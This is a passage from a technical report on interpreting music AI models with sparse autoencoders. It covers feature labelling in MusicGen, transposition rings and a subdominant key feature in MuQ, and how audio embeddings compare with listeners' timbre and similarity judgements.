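The encoder of an SAE computes a strength for every feature, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths. Singh and colleagues used a version that keeps only the k strongest features:

h = ReLU(W_e·x + b_e)

z = P_k(h)

x̂ = W_d·z + b_d

x is the activation for one slice of sound. W_e contains a list of weights for each feature, and b_e and b_d are learned constants. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and P_k sets everything except the k largest numbers to zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of at most k directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength, plus the constant b_d. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂.

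Suppose an activation has only three numbers, x = (5, 0.3, 2), the dictionary has four features, and k is 2. To keep the arithmetic short, the constants are zero and the encoder uses the same weights as the decoder.

| Feature | Direction | Weighted sum | After ReLU | After keeping the top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
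| 4 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −1.78 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder returns 5 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (5, 0, 2), with a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. Two features now describe the slice but omit a small detail.

The largest SAEs for MusicGen turned 2,048 numbers into 65,536 possible features, of which only 32 or 100 could be active at once. This limit favours features that are useful for many recordings.

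### From 160,000 clips to 4,697 features

Singh and colleagues used MusicSet, a collection of about 160,000 clips, most around ten seconds long. They ran the clips through the smallest and largest versions of MusicGen without text descriptions, recorded the activations at five layers of each model, and trained 18 SAEs with different settings.

Each slice lasts only 20 milliseconds, which is too short to interpret by ear, so the researchers averaged each feature's strength over the whole clip and used the ten clips with the highest averages as the feature's examples. They discarded features that were active in fewer than 1% or more than 25% of the clips they tested. This left 4,697 features, of which 2,344 came from a single SAE on the second layer of the large model. Most layers of the small model yielded fewer than 100. Several SAEs may each have a feature for the same instrument, so there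 may be fewer distinct concepts than features.

Listening to ten clips for every feature would take about 130 hours, so Singh and colleagues automated the labelling. They joined each feature's ten clips together and prompted Gemini 1.5 Flash, an audio-language model from Google, to describe what the clips had in common. They also ran the clips through Essentia, a software library whose classifiers predict tags for genre, mood and instruments. To score how well each label fitted the clips, they used CLAP, a network that places text and sound in a common space. Labels tended to score higher in later layers, so the half of the features that came from the large model's second layer were probably not the easiest to interpret.

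Eighty people then judged the labels, 40 for each method. Each person heard three clips for each of ten features, picked the best of the proposed labels and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. Average confidence was 3.96 for Essentia's labels and 3.19 for Gemini's, where 3 means "somewhat confident" and 4 "fairly confident". Essentia chooses from fixed lists of tags, many of them broad, and people can more easily be confident that three clips are all "rock" than that they share something more specific. With 400 features per method, each feature had one listener on average, so the ratings don't measure whether people agree about a feature. A control with three clips chosen at random would show how often people are confident in a label when no feature connects the clips.

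### Familiar features and unfamiliar ones

Singh and colleagues also labelled some features by hand. These eight, all from the large model, are their main examples.

| Feature | What its strongest clips contain |
|---|---|
| *Familiar* | |
| Taiko drums | Large Japanese drums, and a few other low drums |
| Hardstyle techno | Very fast electronic music with distorted, pitched kick drums |
| Baroque harpsichord | Baroque pieces on the harpsichord, and one played by strings |
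| Rock guitar solos | Electric guitar solos with typical bends and vibrato |
| *Unfamiliar* | |
| Electronic beeps and boops | Synthetic beeps, buzzes and glitches from various styles |
| Single instrument, single note | One sustained note on any of several instruments |
| Oscillating bell-like timbres | Bell-like sounds that pulse over time |
| Romantic Poppy MIDI Piano | Sentimental piano pop played by a computer, with even timing and loudness |

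The researchers present the unfamiliar features as hypotheses about musical structure that further research could confirm or reject. To show that a pattern can matter in music before theorists have a term for it, they cite Robert Gjerdingen, a theorist who argued that eighteenth-century composers learned a stock of standard phrases by practice, long before anyone named or catalogued them.

Steering provides evidence that MusicGen causally uses some of the features. Singh and colleagues measured gains when they steered MusicGen with 15% to 35% of them. In a listening test, 66 of 100 choices went to the steered clip. If people had been guessing between a steered and an unsteered clip, a result at least this high would occur in about one in 1,000 tests. This is stronger evidence of causal use than Vélez Vásquez and colleagues obtained when they tried to introduce a new instrument by replacing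 components of MusicGen. Most features lack such evidence, but MusicGen may still use them, since the steering may have been too weak or applied in the wrong layer.

### Why chords and keys are missing

None of the eight examples is a chord, key, scale or metre, and neither are any of the 23 hand-labelled features on the Singh and colleagues project page, which include ska, saxophone, drum roll and "Epic Battle Music". The procedure would have hidden most harmonic features even if they existed, so these examples don't show that MusicGen organises music by timbre and genre and makes little use of harmony.

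The filter counted a feature as active in a clip if its strength was above zero in any slice. A feature for minor chords, or for the first beat of the bar, would be active in far more than a quarter of all clips, so the filter would remove it. The filter could also remove a feature for a rarer concept, such as an unusual chord, if the feature sometimes switched on by accident. If this happened independently in one slice out of 1,000, a ten-second clip, which has 500 slices, would have a 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 39% chance of containing at least one accident, so the feature would also exceed the limit of a quarter of clips.

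Averaging over the clip also favours qualities that last. A harpsichord usually plays throughout a clip, but the dominant chord of a cadence may last only half a second, and a feature that responds only to that chord would then average at most a twentieth of its peak strength. The ten clips chosen for such a feature would consist mostly of other music, and someone asked what they had in common would probably name the genre.

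This could explain some of the odd features. The project page lists one called "Bb4 Pedal Tone", which would be the B flat above middle C continuing while the other parts change. If MusicGen had an ordinary feature for that pitch, its average would be highest in clips where the note never stops, so it would look like a feature for pedal tones. "Single instrument, single note" could similarly be a feature for any held note, seen only in its most extreme examples. Checking when each feature is active in more typical clips would distinguish these possibilities.

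*Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs on the compressed audio of several codecs. It uses linear probes to relate the features to pitch, loudness and timbre, rather than looking for what whole clips have in common.

The labelling was also biased against harmony. Essentia's classifiers in this study had no category for chords or keys, and the instructions to Gemini gave examples of genres, instruments, recording techniques and broader ideas such as "serene woodwinds arrangement", but none from harmony. Finally, an SAE describes activations as sums of directions, so it may find no feature for a concept that a model stores non-linearly, as MusicGen may do with chord quality.

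### Which features really lack a name

Music theory has many more words for pitch than for timbre and production, so a feature for timbre can easily fall outside it without being new. Other fields have terms for several of the unfamiliar examples. Acousticians call the pulsing of two slightly mistuned tones beating, producers call notes aligned to a strict time grid quantised, and musicians call a long, continuous note a drone. Singh and colleagues also described every example in a few words of English. Their examples support the claim that MusicGen's features cut across the categories of theory, but not the stronger claim that some features cannot be put into words.

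The stronger claim requires a feature whose clips people reliably hear as belonging together but cannot describe in the same way. Verena Szojak and Verena Praher report a suitable kind of test in *Concept-based Explanations for Music Emotion Recognition* (Sounding Future, 2025). They studied a network that sorts music into four groups of emotions and extracted its concepts without labels, using non-negative matrix factorisation. Like an SAE, this method describes activations as sums of a few recurring patterns.

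Thirteen people who had learned an instrument heard ten sets of four clips. Three clips in each set were the strongest examples of one concept, and the fourth, the intruder, was the weakest. They tried to find the intruder and then described what the other clips had in common. They found the intruder 76% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing, but the rate for individual concepts ranged from 31% to 100%. This is a fairly easy test, because the intruder is the most different clip available and might stand out for an unrelated reason, such as its loudness.

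Every participant found the intruder for one concept, and their descriptions centred on genre, although the network had learned to predict emotion. The participants' descriptions of another concept had no common theme, and only four of the 13 found its intruder, so most of them apparently did not hear the three clips as a group. A concept that people recognise but have no name for would combine a high success rate with scattered descriptions, and neither concept did. The same test would be inexpensive to run on the unfamiliar MusicGen features, and it would have a known chance level, unlike ratings of confidence.

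### Recording artefacts

Some features found in MusicGen are real and audible but not musical. The project page lists "Clipping" (the distortion that occurs when a signal is too loud for the equipment), "Music and Rain" and "Quiet Silence". These categories are useful for predicting recordings but don't explain how music works.

Automatic labels can hide such cases. In *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?*, Li, Liu and Wang (2026) reused one of the SAEs that Singh and colleagues had trained on the small MusicGen. They trained a second network to predict listeners' ratings of AI-generated clips from the SAE's features, then measured how each feature's contribution to the prediction correlated with the actual ratings. Gemini 2.5 Flash and a professional music producer each labelled the features that had the highest and lowest correlations. The producer saw neither the correlations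 nor Gemini's labels.

| Correlation with ratings | Gemini's label | Producer's label |
|---|---|---|
| +0.54 | classical, string | string classical |
| +0.43 | pop, upbeat | clear pop with vocals and beat |
| −0.46 | classical, melancholic | dissonant violin texture |
| −0.48 | silence | end-of-sequence or delay tokens |
| −0.60 | rock, energetic | loud noise, random trumpet |
| −0.61 | classical, calm | random high-frequency noise |

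The producer and Gemini agreed about the features linked to high ratings, but Gemini assigned an ordinary genre and mood to features the producer heard as noise. The "silence" feature appears to mark tokens that organise MusicGen's input and have no musical meaning. Only one producer took part, and AI-generated clips probably contain more noise than MusicSet does. Still, automatic labels could make MusicGen's features look more like human categories than they are.

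The features predicted listeners' quality ratings of new clips quite well, with correlations of about 0.8 on most of the five collections that Li and colleagues tested. But the second network learned from such ratings, so this result doesn't show that MusicGen itself distinguishes good music from bad.

Duplicates in the data could produce another kind of artefact. MusicSet draws on a collection called MusicBench, and *Mustango* (2023) describes how many of that collection's clips were copied 11 times, with changes to the pitch, tempo or volume. If several of a feature's ten clips were copies of the same recording, they would sound alike for a trivial reason. Removing copies before choosing the examples would rule this out.

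### Features that depend on the autoencoder

The SAE itself can also create features that look meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and tested how many SAEs could recover. When some directions were much more common than others, as is likely in real models, three types of SAE recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The top-k type, which Singh and colleagues used, recovered 43%. All the SAEs reconstructed the activations fairly well, but they recovered mainly the most common directions.

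In a second experiment, on language models, Korznikov and colleagues fixed part of each SAE at random values or kept it close to them. These SAEs scored 0.87 on an automatic test of feature interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. If the same holds for music, ten clips that share an audible quality are weak evidence that the feature is a unit in MusicGen. Training a partly random SAE on MusicGen's activations and labelling its features the same way would show how many features get labels like "taiko drums" even when the SAE isn't fully trained.

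Another check is to train the SAE again from a different random start. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) did this with two speech models and found that more than half of the features stayed consistent. A substantial share did not, so "oscillating bell-like timbres" should reappear in a second SAE before anyone treats it as one of MusicGen's concepts.

### One concept spread over several features

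Even a stable feature may combine several concepts or capture only part of one. Most harpsichord recordings are of Baroque music, so an SAE can save space by using one feature for both the instrument and the style. The string ensemble among the harpsichord clips suggests this happened. The feature "Romantic Poppy MIDI Piano" combines an instrument, a genre and a production method, which may also occur together in the training data.

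Work on music search suggests that fragments are common. In *Steering Dense Music Retrieval with Open-Vocabulary Concept Discovery*, Guinot, Riou and colleagues (2026) wanted to let users ask for music like a given track but, for example, without the guitar. They trained SAEs on numerical summaries of ten-second clips from CLAP and from MuQ, then looked for features matching about 300 tags for genre, mood, instrument, use and era. The usual method picks the feature whose direction is closest to the numerical summary of the written tag. They found that a tag usually had several features that stood out, rarely just one.

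The features closest to a tag's written word were often not the ones active in recordings with that tag. A classifier given only those features scored about 50% at recognising tagged recordings, which is chance. Guinot and colleagues instead searched for a small group of features that together reproduce the numbers for the tag while staying close to those of real recordings. With these groups, the classifier scored between 65% and 80%. Using them to adjust a search also changed the intended quality more for the same amount of unwanted change elsewhere.

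If "piano" is spread over several features in MusicGen too, one of them might cover only sentimental, computer-played piano pop. Music theory would have no name for that feature because the SAE had split an ordinary concept, though the features together would correspond to the piano. Comparing the clips that activate a feature most with those that activate it least, as *AR&D* (2026) does for audio-language models, can help identify features that mix unrelated things. This method still examines features one at a time, and Lin and Xia object that doing so overlooks the relations between them, such as those between versions of the same pattern in different keys.

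## A model that marks the key by its fourth note

Lin and Xia looked for groups of features that represent the same musical pattern at different pitches. In the encoder MuQ, they found a group of twelve features that tracks the key by the fourth note of its scale, the subdominant. During a piece in B flat major, one of the twelve is active only when a chord on E flat sounds. In C major, another does the same for chords on F. They found no such group for the tonic, even though music theory defines a key by its tonic. A probe could still detect the tonic, and they conclude that a probe may assemble a concept that the model does not represent separately.

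### Orbits under transposition

Transposing a C major chord up a semitone gives C sharp major, and after twelve such steps the chord is C major again, ignoring the octave. Lin and Xia call these twelve chords an orbit, a term from mathematics. The root changes at every step, but the intervals above it stay the same, and those intervals are what musicians mean by "major chord".

Orbits can have other shapes. A drum pattern has no pitch to move, so its orbit has one member. Transposing a melody upward never returns it to its starting height, so the orbit of a melody at a particular height is an open chain. Orbits also save labelling work, because a researcher who identifies one feature in a ring as C major can name the other eleven from their order.

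### Three copies and three dictionaries

Lin and Xia used 326 songs from Slakh2100, a collection of synthesised instrumental music. They made copies of each song shifted up or down by as much as two semitones, with the timing unchanged. For each training example, they took three copies a semitone apart, ran them through the music model and trained a separate SAE on each. They did this for both MuQ and MusicFM.

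Three SAEs trained independently would number their features in unrelated orders. To prevent this, the researchers made all three use the same feature numbers at the same moment. They rescaled each SAE's activations to make them comparable and took the highest of the three values for each feature number. They then kept only the 32, 48 or 64 feature numbers with the largest results, using the same set in all three SAEs.

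Suppose feature 7 of the middle SAE comes to represent a C major chord. At the same moment, the higher copy contains a C sharp major chord, which feature 7 of the high SAE has to help reconstruct. Training therefore encourages features with the same number to represent the same pattern a semitone apart, but doesn't guarantee it.

C sharp major chords also occur in the middle copies of other songs, where a different feature, say number 52, represents them. Feature 52 of the middle SAE should then point in nearly the same direction as feature 7 of the high SAE, which makes it the successor of feature 7. In general, the successor of feature i is the feature j with the highest value of

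½ [cos(w_i^high, w_j^middle) + cos(w_i^middle, w_j^low)]

Here w is a feature's direction in the named SAE, and the cosine is 1 for identical directions. The first term compares j with a raised version of i, and the second compares i with a lowered version of j. The researchers accepted a link only if the larger cosine reached a set threshold, and they kept only the best link when several features had the same successor. The links form either a ring, which returns to the starting feature, or a chain, which ends at a feature with no successor.

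The links use no musical labels, but Lin and Xia used labels in two other steps. They chose songs using automatic key labels so that the 24 keys were about equally common. They also ranked saved versions of the SAEs by how well the features closest to a supervised chord probe recognised chords. This ranking may have favoured SAEs with clear chord features, but it gave no obvious advantage to the subdominant.

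### Chord rings in both models

MuQ and MusicFM each produced a ring for major chords, a ring for minor chords and a long chain that roughly follows the melody. Lin and Xia tested the chord rings by averaging the 24 features over each chord and taking the strongest as the answer. They compared the results with those of linear probes trained on the same songs with chord labels. The table shows the percentage of answers with both root and quality correct when both methods were given the true times of the chord changes.

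| Model and method | Chinese pop | Japanese pop | Synthesised songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuQ, rings | 79.0 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| MuQ, probe | 81.5 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| MusicFM, rings | 76.5 | 75.6 | 80.1 |
| MusicFM, probe | 80.1 | 80.2 | 85.7 |

The accuracy of MuQ's rings was within five percentage points of the probe's on every collection, although naming the features took only a few labelled examples. When the times of the chord changes came from another SAE feature, the rings' accuracy was between 74% and 77%.

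These rings are better evidence of distinct chord features than a probe's accuracy, because the SAEs were trained without chord labels. But even if MuQ represented C, E and G separately, an SAE might create one feature for all three because they so often sound together.

### The subdominant ring

The third ring appeared only in MuQ. In major keys, its features respond to the subdominant chord, as in the examples from B flat and C major. In minor keys, the ring tends to follow the relative major. During F chords, a piece in A minor therefore activates the same feature as one in C major, although the subdominant of A minor is D. The ring identifies which seven notes are in use, but not which one is the tonic. Aria, a very different model, also had particular trouble separating relative keys.

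If F is the fourth note of a major scale, C must be the first, so the ring contains familiar information, but its timing differs from theory. For a musician, a piece in C major is in that key throughout, with the C chord as the point of reference, whereas the ring responds only when an F chord arrives.

Lin and Xia checked this with 96 short synthetic pieces, covering all 24 keys on piano, strings, woodwinds and brass. Each began with ten seconds of a scale, followed by a chord progression. A person can easily recognise the key from the scale, but Lin and Xia found no evidence of the key in the features until a subdominant chord sounded.

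They also used the ring to find the key of real recordings, by averaging its features over 30 seconds and assuming that the strongest one marked the subdominant. Relative keys count as the same, so there are twelve possible answers and guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. For comparison, they trained a linear probe to detect subdominant chords, and an ordinary SAE without shifted copies, from which they selected the twelve features whose weights were most similar to the probe's. Table entries are percentages of whole tracks.

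| Method | Possible keys | Mixed genres (FMAKv2) | Nine genres (GTZAN) | Electronic dance music (GiantSteps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuQ, subdominant ring | 12 | 56.9 | 51.6 | 50.5 |
| MuQ, subdominant probe | 12 | 54.7 | 48.8 | 47.7 |
| MuQ, ordinary SAE | 12 | 56.6 | 48.8 | 47.2 |
| MusicFM, subdominant probe | 12 | 50.9 | 48.3 | 40.9 |
| MusicFM, ordinary SAE | 12 | 35.1 | 30.6 | 26.0 |
| MuQ, chord rings and a rule | 24 | 64.1 | 58.7 | 62.4 |
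| S-KEY, a dedicated key finder | 24 | 64.9 | 65.5 | 64.4 |

The subdominant ring did slightly better than the supervised probe on all three collections. The chord rings were more accurate still, even though that method also had to tell major from minor. It scores each key with a rule that Lin and Xia wrote by hand. The score for C major, for example, is the strength of the C major chord, plus 0.4 times F major, plus 0.4 times G major, plus 0.1 times the stronger of D minor and A minor. The subdominant ring is therefore not the best source of information about key in MuQ. One likely reason is that some 30-second excerpts contain no subdominant chord.

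### A tonic that only the probe finds

Lin and Xia had expected to find rings for the tonic and dominant too. To see whether MuQ contained the information at all, they trained one linear probe for each of the three functions. For example, the tonic probe had to respond to a C chord when the key was C major, but not to a C chord in another major key. All three probes found a signal, which was strongest for the subdominant.

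They then looked in the ordinary SAE for the features closest to each probe. The subdominant features worked about as well as the probe, but the tonic and dominant features did not work (see the table). Since a simple rule can compute the key from chords, the researchers suggest that the probe derived the tonic from other information. In this report's terms, the tonic would then be decodable from MuQ without being a distinct feature.

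Lin and Xia argue that a concept a probe finds may not exist in the model as a unit, whereas the more common complaint is that the model may not use it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which probes accurately recovered concepts that were irrelevant to a network's task, and others in which removing a property often left the predictions unchanged.

The chord rule doesn't quite prove this, because it combines chords from 30 seconds of music, while the tonic probe uses the activation from a single moment. During a C major chord, the chord features alone don't show whether C is the tonic. Training a probe on the chord features from a single moment would be a fairer test of how much of the tonic signal they can supply.

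The tonic probe could also succeed in a simpler way. Lin and Xia averaged the probe's output over 30 seconds before choosing a key, so a probe that had only learned to recognise chord roots would choose the most common root, which in a major piece is often the tonic. The probe should therefore find a weak tonic signal even if MuQ has no concept of a tonic. This shortcut would help the subdominant probe much less, so that probe's greater success suggests MuQ does treat subdominant chords differently.

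The probes also did not fairly test for the tonic in minor keys. Lin and Xia defined all three functions by the relative major, to match the ring they had already found. In A minor, the "tonic" probe therefore had to respond to C chords and ignore A minor chords. About half of the training songs were in minor keys, so a MuQ feature for the true tonic of both major and minor keys would have matched this probe poorly. The ring search found no tonic either, and that result is better evidence because the search did not depend on these definitions.

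The results for MusicFM support the same argument more clearly. The subdominant probe was only 0.5 to 7 points less accurate on MusicFM than on MuQ, but the matching features of the ordinary SAE were 18 to 22 points less accurate. The method can find subdominant features, since it found them in MuQ, so the subdominant is apparently much less distinct in MusicFM, though nearly as decodable. Key in general is also about equally decodable from the two models. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, MusicFM scored 63.3, less than four points below MuQ.

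It is not known why the models differ. Both use target tokens derived from mel spectrograms, but MusicFM's come from a random projection that requires no training (Won, Hung and Le, 2023, *A Foundation Model for Music Informatics*). *MuQ* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a learned compression and improved the model by training it in several rounds. Either change could have made the subdominant more distinct.

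### What a sparse autoencoder can miss

Even a careful search of an SAE can miss a concept that the model has, for example if it covers only the features closest to a probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this way of choosing features in a language model, using a probe for whether statements were true. The features closest to the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's answers. Switching off features on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that were only close to the probe. MuQ could similarly have a tonic feature that isn't among those closest to Lin and Xia's probe.

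Chance is another possible cause. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained large SAEs on a language model from different random starting values and found that only 30% of the features were shared. Top-k SAEs, the type used on MuQ, depended more on the starting values than an older type. Lin and Xia therefore repeated their training with several starting values. The chord and subdominant structures remained identifiable in four runs, but only under a looser rule that allowed each feature up to ten links in each direction. The subdominant ring is therefore unlikely to be an accident. More runs would be needed to establish whether a tonic ring is equally unlikely to appear.

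Rarity is a less plausible explanation for the missing tonic, because tonic chords usually occur more often than subdominant ones. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs recover mainly the most common directions. When all directions in their artificial data were equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them.

Ordinary SAEs handle each moment separately, which is a more serious problem for the study of key. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), their training objective treats a feature's activity at one moment as independent of its activity at the next. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) found that SAEs trained on text favour features for particular words or grammatical forms over lasting ones such as the topic. When they rewarded some features for staying similarly active from one word to the next, those features reflected the topic much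 more clearly.

A key resembles a topic in that it usually lasts for many bars. MuQ may have a steady representation of key that an ordinary SAE splits among features that are active more briefly. That could explain why the ring is active only during certain chords, but not why those chords are subdominants. Applying the modified SAE to MuQ would be a direct way to look for a steady key feature.

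MuQ might also represent the key as a position on a circle, as the small chord networks did. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found similar curved shapes for days, colours and temperatures in a language model, and showed in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that SAEs tend to break such shapes into fragments. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom argue that an SAE is biased towards a separate feature for each day of the week, while the model may combine a few features to represent them all.

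If this applies to MuQ, the twelve subdominant features could be pieces of one circle. Asking whether the model represents the tonic or the subdominant would then make less sense, because the same circle gives either one, depending on where the labels start. A concept's absence from an SAE's list of features is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it, especially when related concepts are present.

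It is also unknown whether MuQ uses the ring, because Lin and Xia did not alter its features and observe the effect. Researchers could test this by activating the feature for another key and checking whether MuQ's predictions for hidden stretches of a recording change to fit that key.

### What the semitone steps and the synthetic songs contribute

Lin and Xia acknowledge that the rings of twelve may be partly due to their choice of step. With steps of half a semitone, a chord would take 24 steps to return to its starting point. *Equivariant Music Transformer* (2026) says such regular behaviour under transposition can serve as a supervision signal for music models. The method therefore relies on some knowledge of Western music, even though it needs few labels.

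However, the step size did not force the links to form rings. The features that follow the melody form an open chain, so the closed chord rings suggest that chord features do not depend on the octave. Unlike MERT's training targets, this model's did not have octaves built in, because mel spectrograms do not divide every octave into the same number of bands. Overlapping harmonics could still help to close the rings. Applying the method directly to spectrograms would show whether finding the rings requires a trained music model.

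Semitone steps cannot explain why MuQ has a subdominant ring, because transposition affects tonic, dominant and subdominant chords in the same way. The same procedure produced no such ring in MusicFM. The ordinary SAE provides further evidence. Its subdominant features identified the key almost as well as the ring did, even though this SAE never received the shifted copies.

The synthetic songs may have made the rings more regular. They contained no singing, and selecting them so that each key was equally common reduced differences between keys, much as copying chord sequences into all twelve keys made the circles of fifths more regular. But Lin and Xia repeated the procedure on MuQ with real recordings of Chinese pop songs, and all three rings reappeared. The new subdominant ring identified the key in 59.3% of the mixed-genre tracks, 54.8% of the GTZAN tracks and 49.8% of the dance tracks,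 about as often as the original ring.

Synthetic sound therefore does not cause the subdominant ring. But both collections use Western chords and keys, so neither can show how MuQ represents music that doesn't use them.

### Why the fourth note

Lin and Xia compare the ring to the circle of fifths but do not explain why it should be tied to the subdominant. The following explanation is conjecture. Each major chord belongs to three major keys and has a different function in each. For an F major chord, two other notes are enough to distinguish the three keys.

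| Key | Function of the F major chord | Notes that distinguish the key |
|---|---|---|
| C major | subdominant | B and E |
| F major | tonic | B flat and E |
| B flat major | dominant | B flat and E flat |

An F chord near a B is the subdominant of C major, because the other two major keys that contain the chord, F and B flat, have B flat instead of B. One nearby note is therefore enough to identify the subdominant, whereas identifying the tonic requires both B flat and E. MuQ learns from the music on both sides of a gap, so its activation during the F chord could reflect a B that sounds a little earlier or later. The same cue would also explain why the ring follows the relative major, since A minor has the same scale as C major.

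The dominant may be harder to identify this way, even though only B flat major has an E flat. Adding E flat to an F chord makes F7, a four-note chord that composers also use in other keys, so an E flat near an F chord would be a less reliable clue to the key than a B.

Researchers could test this by playing the same F chord after two versions of a melody, one with B and one with B flat. If the conjecture is right, the feature that marks C major should respond only after the version with B. Blues should also cause errors, because its chords often include notes from outside the major scale, such as a B flat in the C chord. Blues had the lowest overall accuracy of the nine genres, but that figure includes key detection from the chord rings, so blues may be harder for both methods.

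## Whether sounds that are close in a model sound alike to people

Lin and Xia could check MuQ's rings against chord and key labels, but testing whether sounds with similar activations also sound alike requires listeners' judgements. Most of the judgements that researchers have compared with networks are about the timbre of single notes or the similarity of short excerpts.

### Turning ratings into a score

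In a typical timbre experiment, listeners hear pairs of notes with the same pitch, loudness and length, and rate how different they sound. To test a network, researchers run the same notes through it and measure the distance between the activations for each pair. Ratings and distances have different scales, so researchers often compare only the order of the pairs, from most to least similar.

One such measure is triplet agreement, which is based on judging which of two sounds is closer to a reference sound. The numbers in this example are invented. They range from 0 for identical sounds to 1 for the largest difference in the experiment.

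| | Oboe | Trumpet | Piano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from the clarinet, as rated by listeners | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Distance from the clarinet in the model | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Listeners and the model both judge the oboe to be closer to the clarinet than the trumpet is, but they disagree about whether the oboe or the piano is closer to it. The ratings for the trumpet and the piano differ by only 0.05, which may be too little to hear, so researchers who require a margin of 0.1 leave out that comparison. The model then agrees with listeners in one of the two remaining comparisons, or 50%, which is what guessing would achieve. Researchers repeat this with every sound as the reference and average the results.

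### The timbre of single notes

In *Assessing the Alignment of Audio Representations with Timbre Similarity Ratings*, Tian, Lattner and Saitis (2025) compared 18 audio representations with people's ratings of how similar sounds are in timbre. They used 2,614 ratings of 334 sounds, drawn from 21 datasets in 11 psychological studies. Three of the representations were direct measurements of the sound, twelve came from existing networks, and three came from a network they trained to work out a synthesizer's settings from its sound. They did not test Jukebox, MusicGen or MuQ, but they included codecs of the type that MusicGen uses.

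The best results came from "style" embeddings, an idea from software that repaints a photograph in the style of a painting. An embedding is usually a network's final output, whereas a style embedding consists of the mean and standard deviation of each feature's activation in several intermediate layers, taken across all positions in the spectrogram. These statistics capture how strong and how variable each property of the sound is, but not where it occurs. The style embedding from CLAP, the network that places text and sound in a common space, agreed with listeners much better than CLAP's final output did, so agreement depends on how the activations are summarized as well as on the network.

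Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), the compressed description of the spectrum's shape that Wei and colleagues used as a baseline, matched the ratings better than many of the trained networks, even though they involve no learning. Training on music did not clearly help. A codec trained on many kinds of audio matched the ratings better than a version trained only on music, though the two also differ in how strongly they compress the sound. Networks trained on people's judgements of distorted speech matched the ratings poorly.

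Braun and Finkelstein (2026) give figures for the same ratings in *FM Synthesizer Audio-Parameter Shared Embeddings*. They trained their own networks only on sounds from one synthesizer, the Yamaha DX7, playing a single pitch.

| Representation | Triplet agreement |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% |
| PANNs, trained to label speech, music and everyday sounds | 61.4% |
| MFCCs | 68.7% |
| Best network trained on the DX7 | 71.3% |
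| LAION-CLAP, a version of CLAP | 71.8% |

The spectrum's shape thus accounts for most of the better networks' performance here. A score of about 70% shows that a network preserves audible differences in timbre, but it is weak evidence that the network has learned to represent timbre as people perceive it.

The score also depends heavily on which sounds are tested. In *Acoustic Representations for Perceptual Timbre Similarity*, Vahidi, Hayes and colleagues (2021) reported results for each dataset separately and compared only the five nearest neighbours of each sound, which removes the easy comparisons. Agreement ranged from 0.41, worse than guessing, to 0.88, for a set that contained only clarinet sounds. Vahidi and colleagues suggest that listeners relied purely on acoustic differences in the clarinet set, but that with mixed instruments they may also respond to the kind of instrument they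 recognise, so a violin and a cello might seem alike partly because both are bowed strings.

Agreement about similarity does not extend to the words people use for timbre. *Do Joint Language-Audio Embeddings Encode Perceptual Timbre Semantics?* (Deng, Pardo and Pappas, 2025) compared listeners' ratings with the closeness of sound and word in four networks. The 34 musically trained listeners had judged how well each of 16 terms, such as "bright" and "raspy", described the sounds of 61 Chinese and Western instruments. The average correlation across the terms was 0.117 for LAION-CLAP, the best of the four, and −0.011 for MuQ-MuLan, a version of MuQ trained further to match music with text. MuQ-MuLan did better when the researchers altered one recording in steps. As they strengthened an effect that people associate with a word, the recording tended to move towards that word in 78% of cases.

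### Excerpts from songs

Similarity between songs involves melody and rhythm as well as timbre. In *Investigation of perceptual music similarity focusing on each instrumental part*, Hashizume and Toda (2025) collected 26,898 answers for a dataset called Inst-Sim-ABX. Participants heard three five-second excerpts, X, A and B, and decided whether A or B was more like X in timbre, rhythm, melody and overall. Some excerpts contained the full mix and others a single instrument. For full mixes, the overall answer matched the melody answer 82.8% of the time, the rhythm answer 82.0% and the timbre answer 74.3%.

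By contrast, an earlier similarity network by the same group matched listeners' answers about timbre more often (74.3%) than their answers about overall similarity (58.5%) when the piano excerpts came from three different songs.

*Interpretable and Perceptually-Aligned Music Similarity with Pretrained Embeddings* (Vohra and Akama, 2026) used the dataset to test CLAP and MuQ-MuLan without further training. The table shows the percentage of triplets on which each network matched the majority of listeners.

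| Excerpt | CLAP, three songs | MuQ-MuLan, three songs | CLAP, X and one option from the same song | MuQ-MuLan, X and one option from the same song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 71.9 | 72.4 | 89.3 | 96.6 |
| Drums | 78.5 | 79.3 | 94.8 | 97.1 |
| Bass | 69.8 | 71.6 | 92.3 | 92.4 |
| Guitar | 64.2 | 66.7 | 87.2 | 87.0 |
| Piano | 68.5 | 66.3 | 94.3 | 95.2 |

The high scores in the last two columns are limited evidence that the networks capture musical similarity. Two excerpts from one song usually share their instruments, tempo and sound quality, so a network can succeed by detecting that they come from the same recording. The comparison of three songs is a better test, and there both networks' judgements differ from listeners' on more than a quarter of the full mixes. The two networks still did about as well as networks built for this task. One exception is the network in *Music Similarity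 Representation Learning Focusing on Individual Instruments with Source Separation* (2025), which reached 75.8% for guitar after training on listeners' preferences and on music from the same synthesised collection as the test.

Vohra and Akama then tried to explain the similarity of full mixes by their parts. They used software to separate each excerpt into bass, drums, guitar, piano, vocals and everything else, ran each part through the network, and combined the results:

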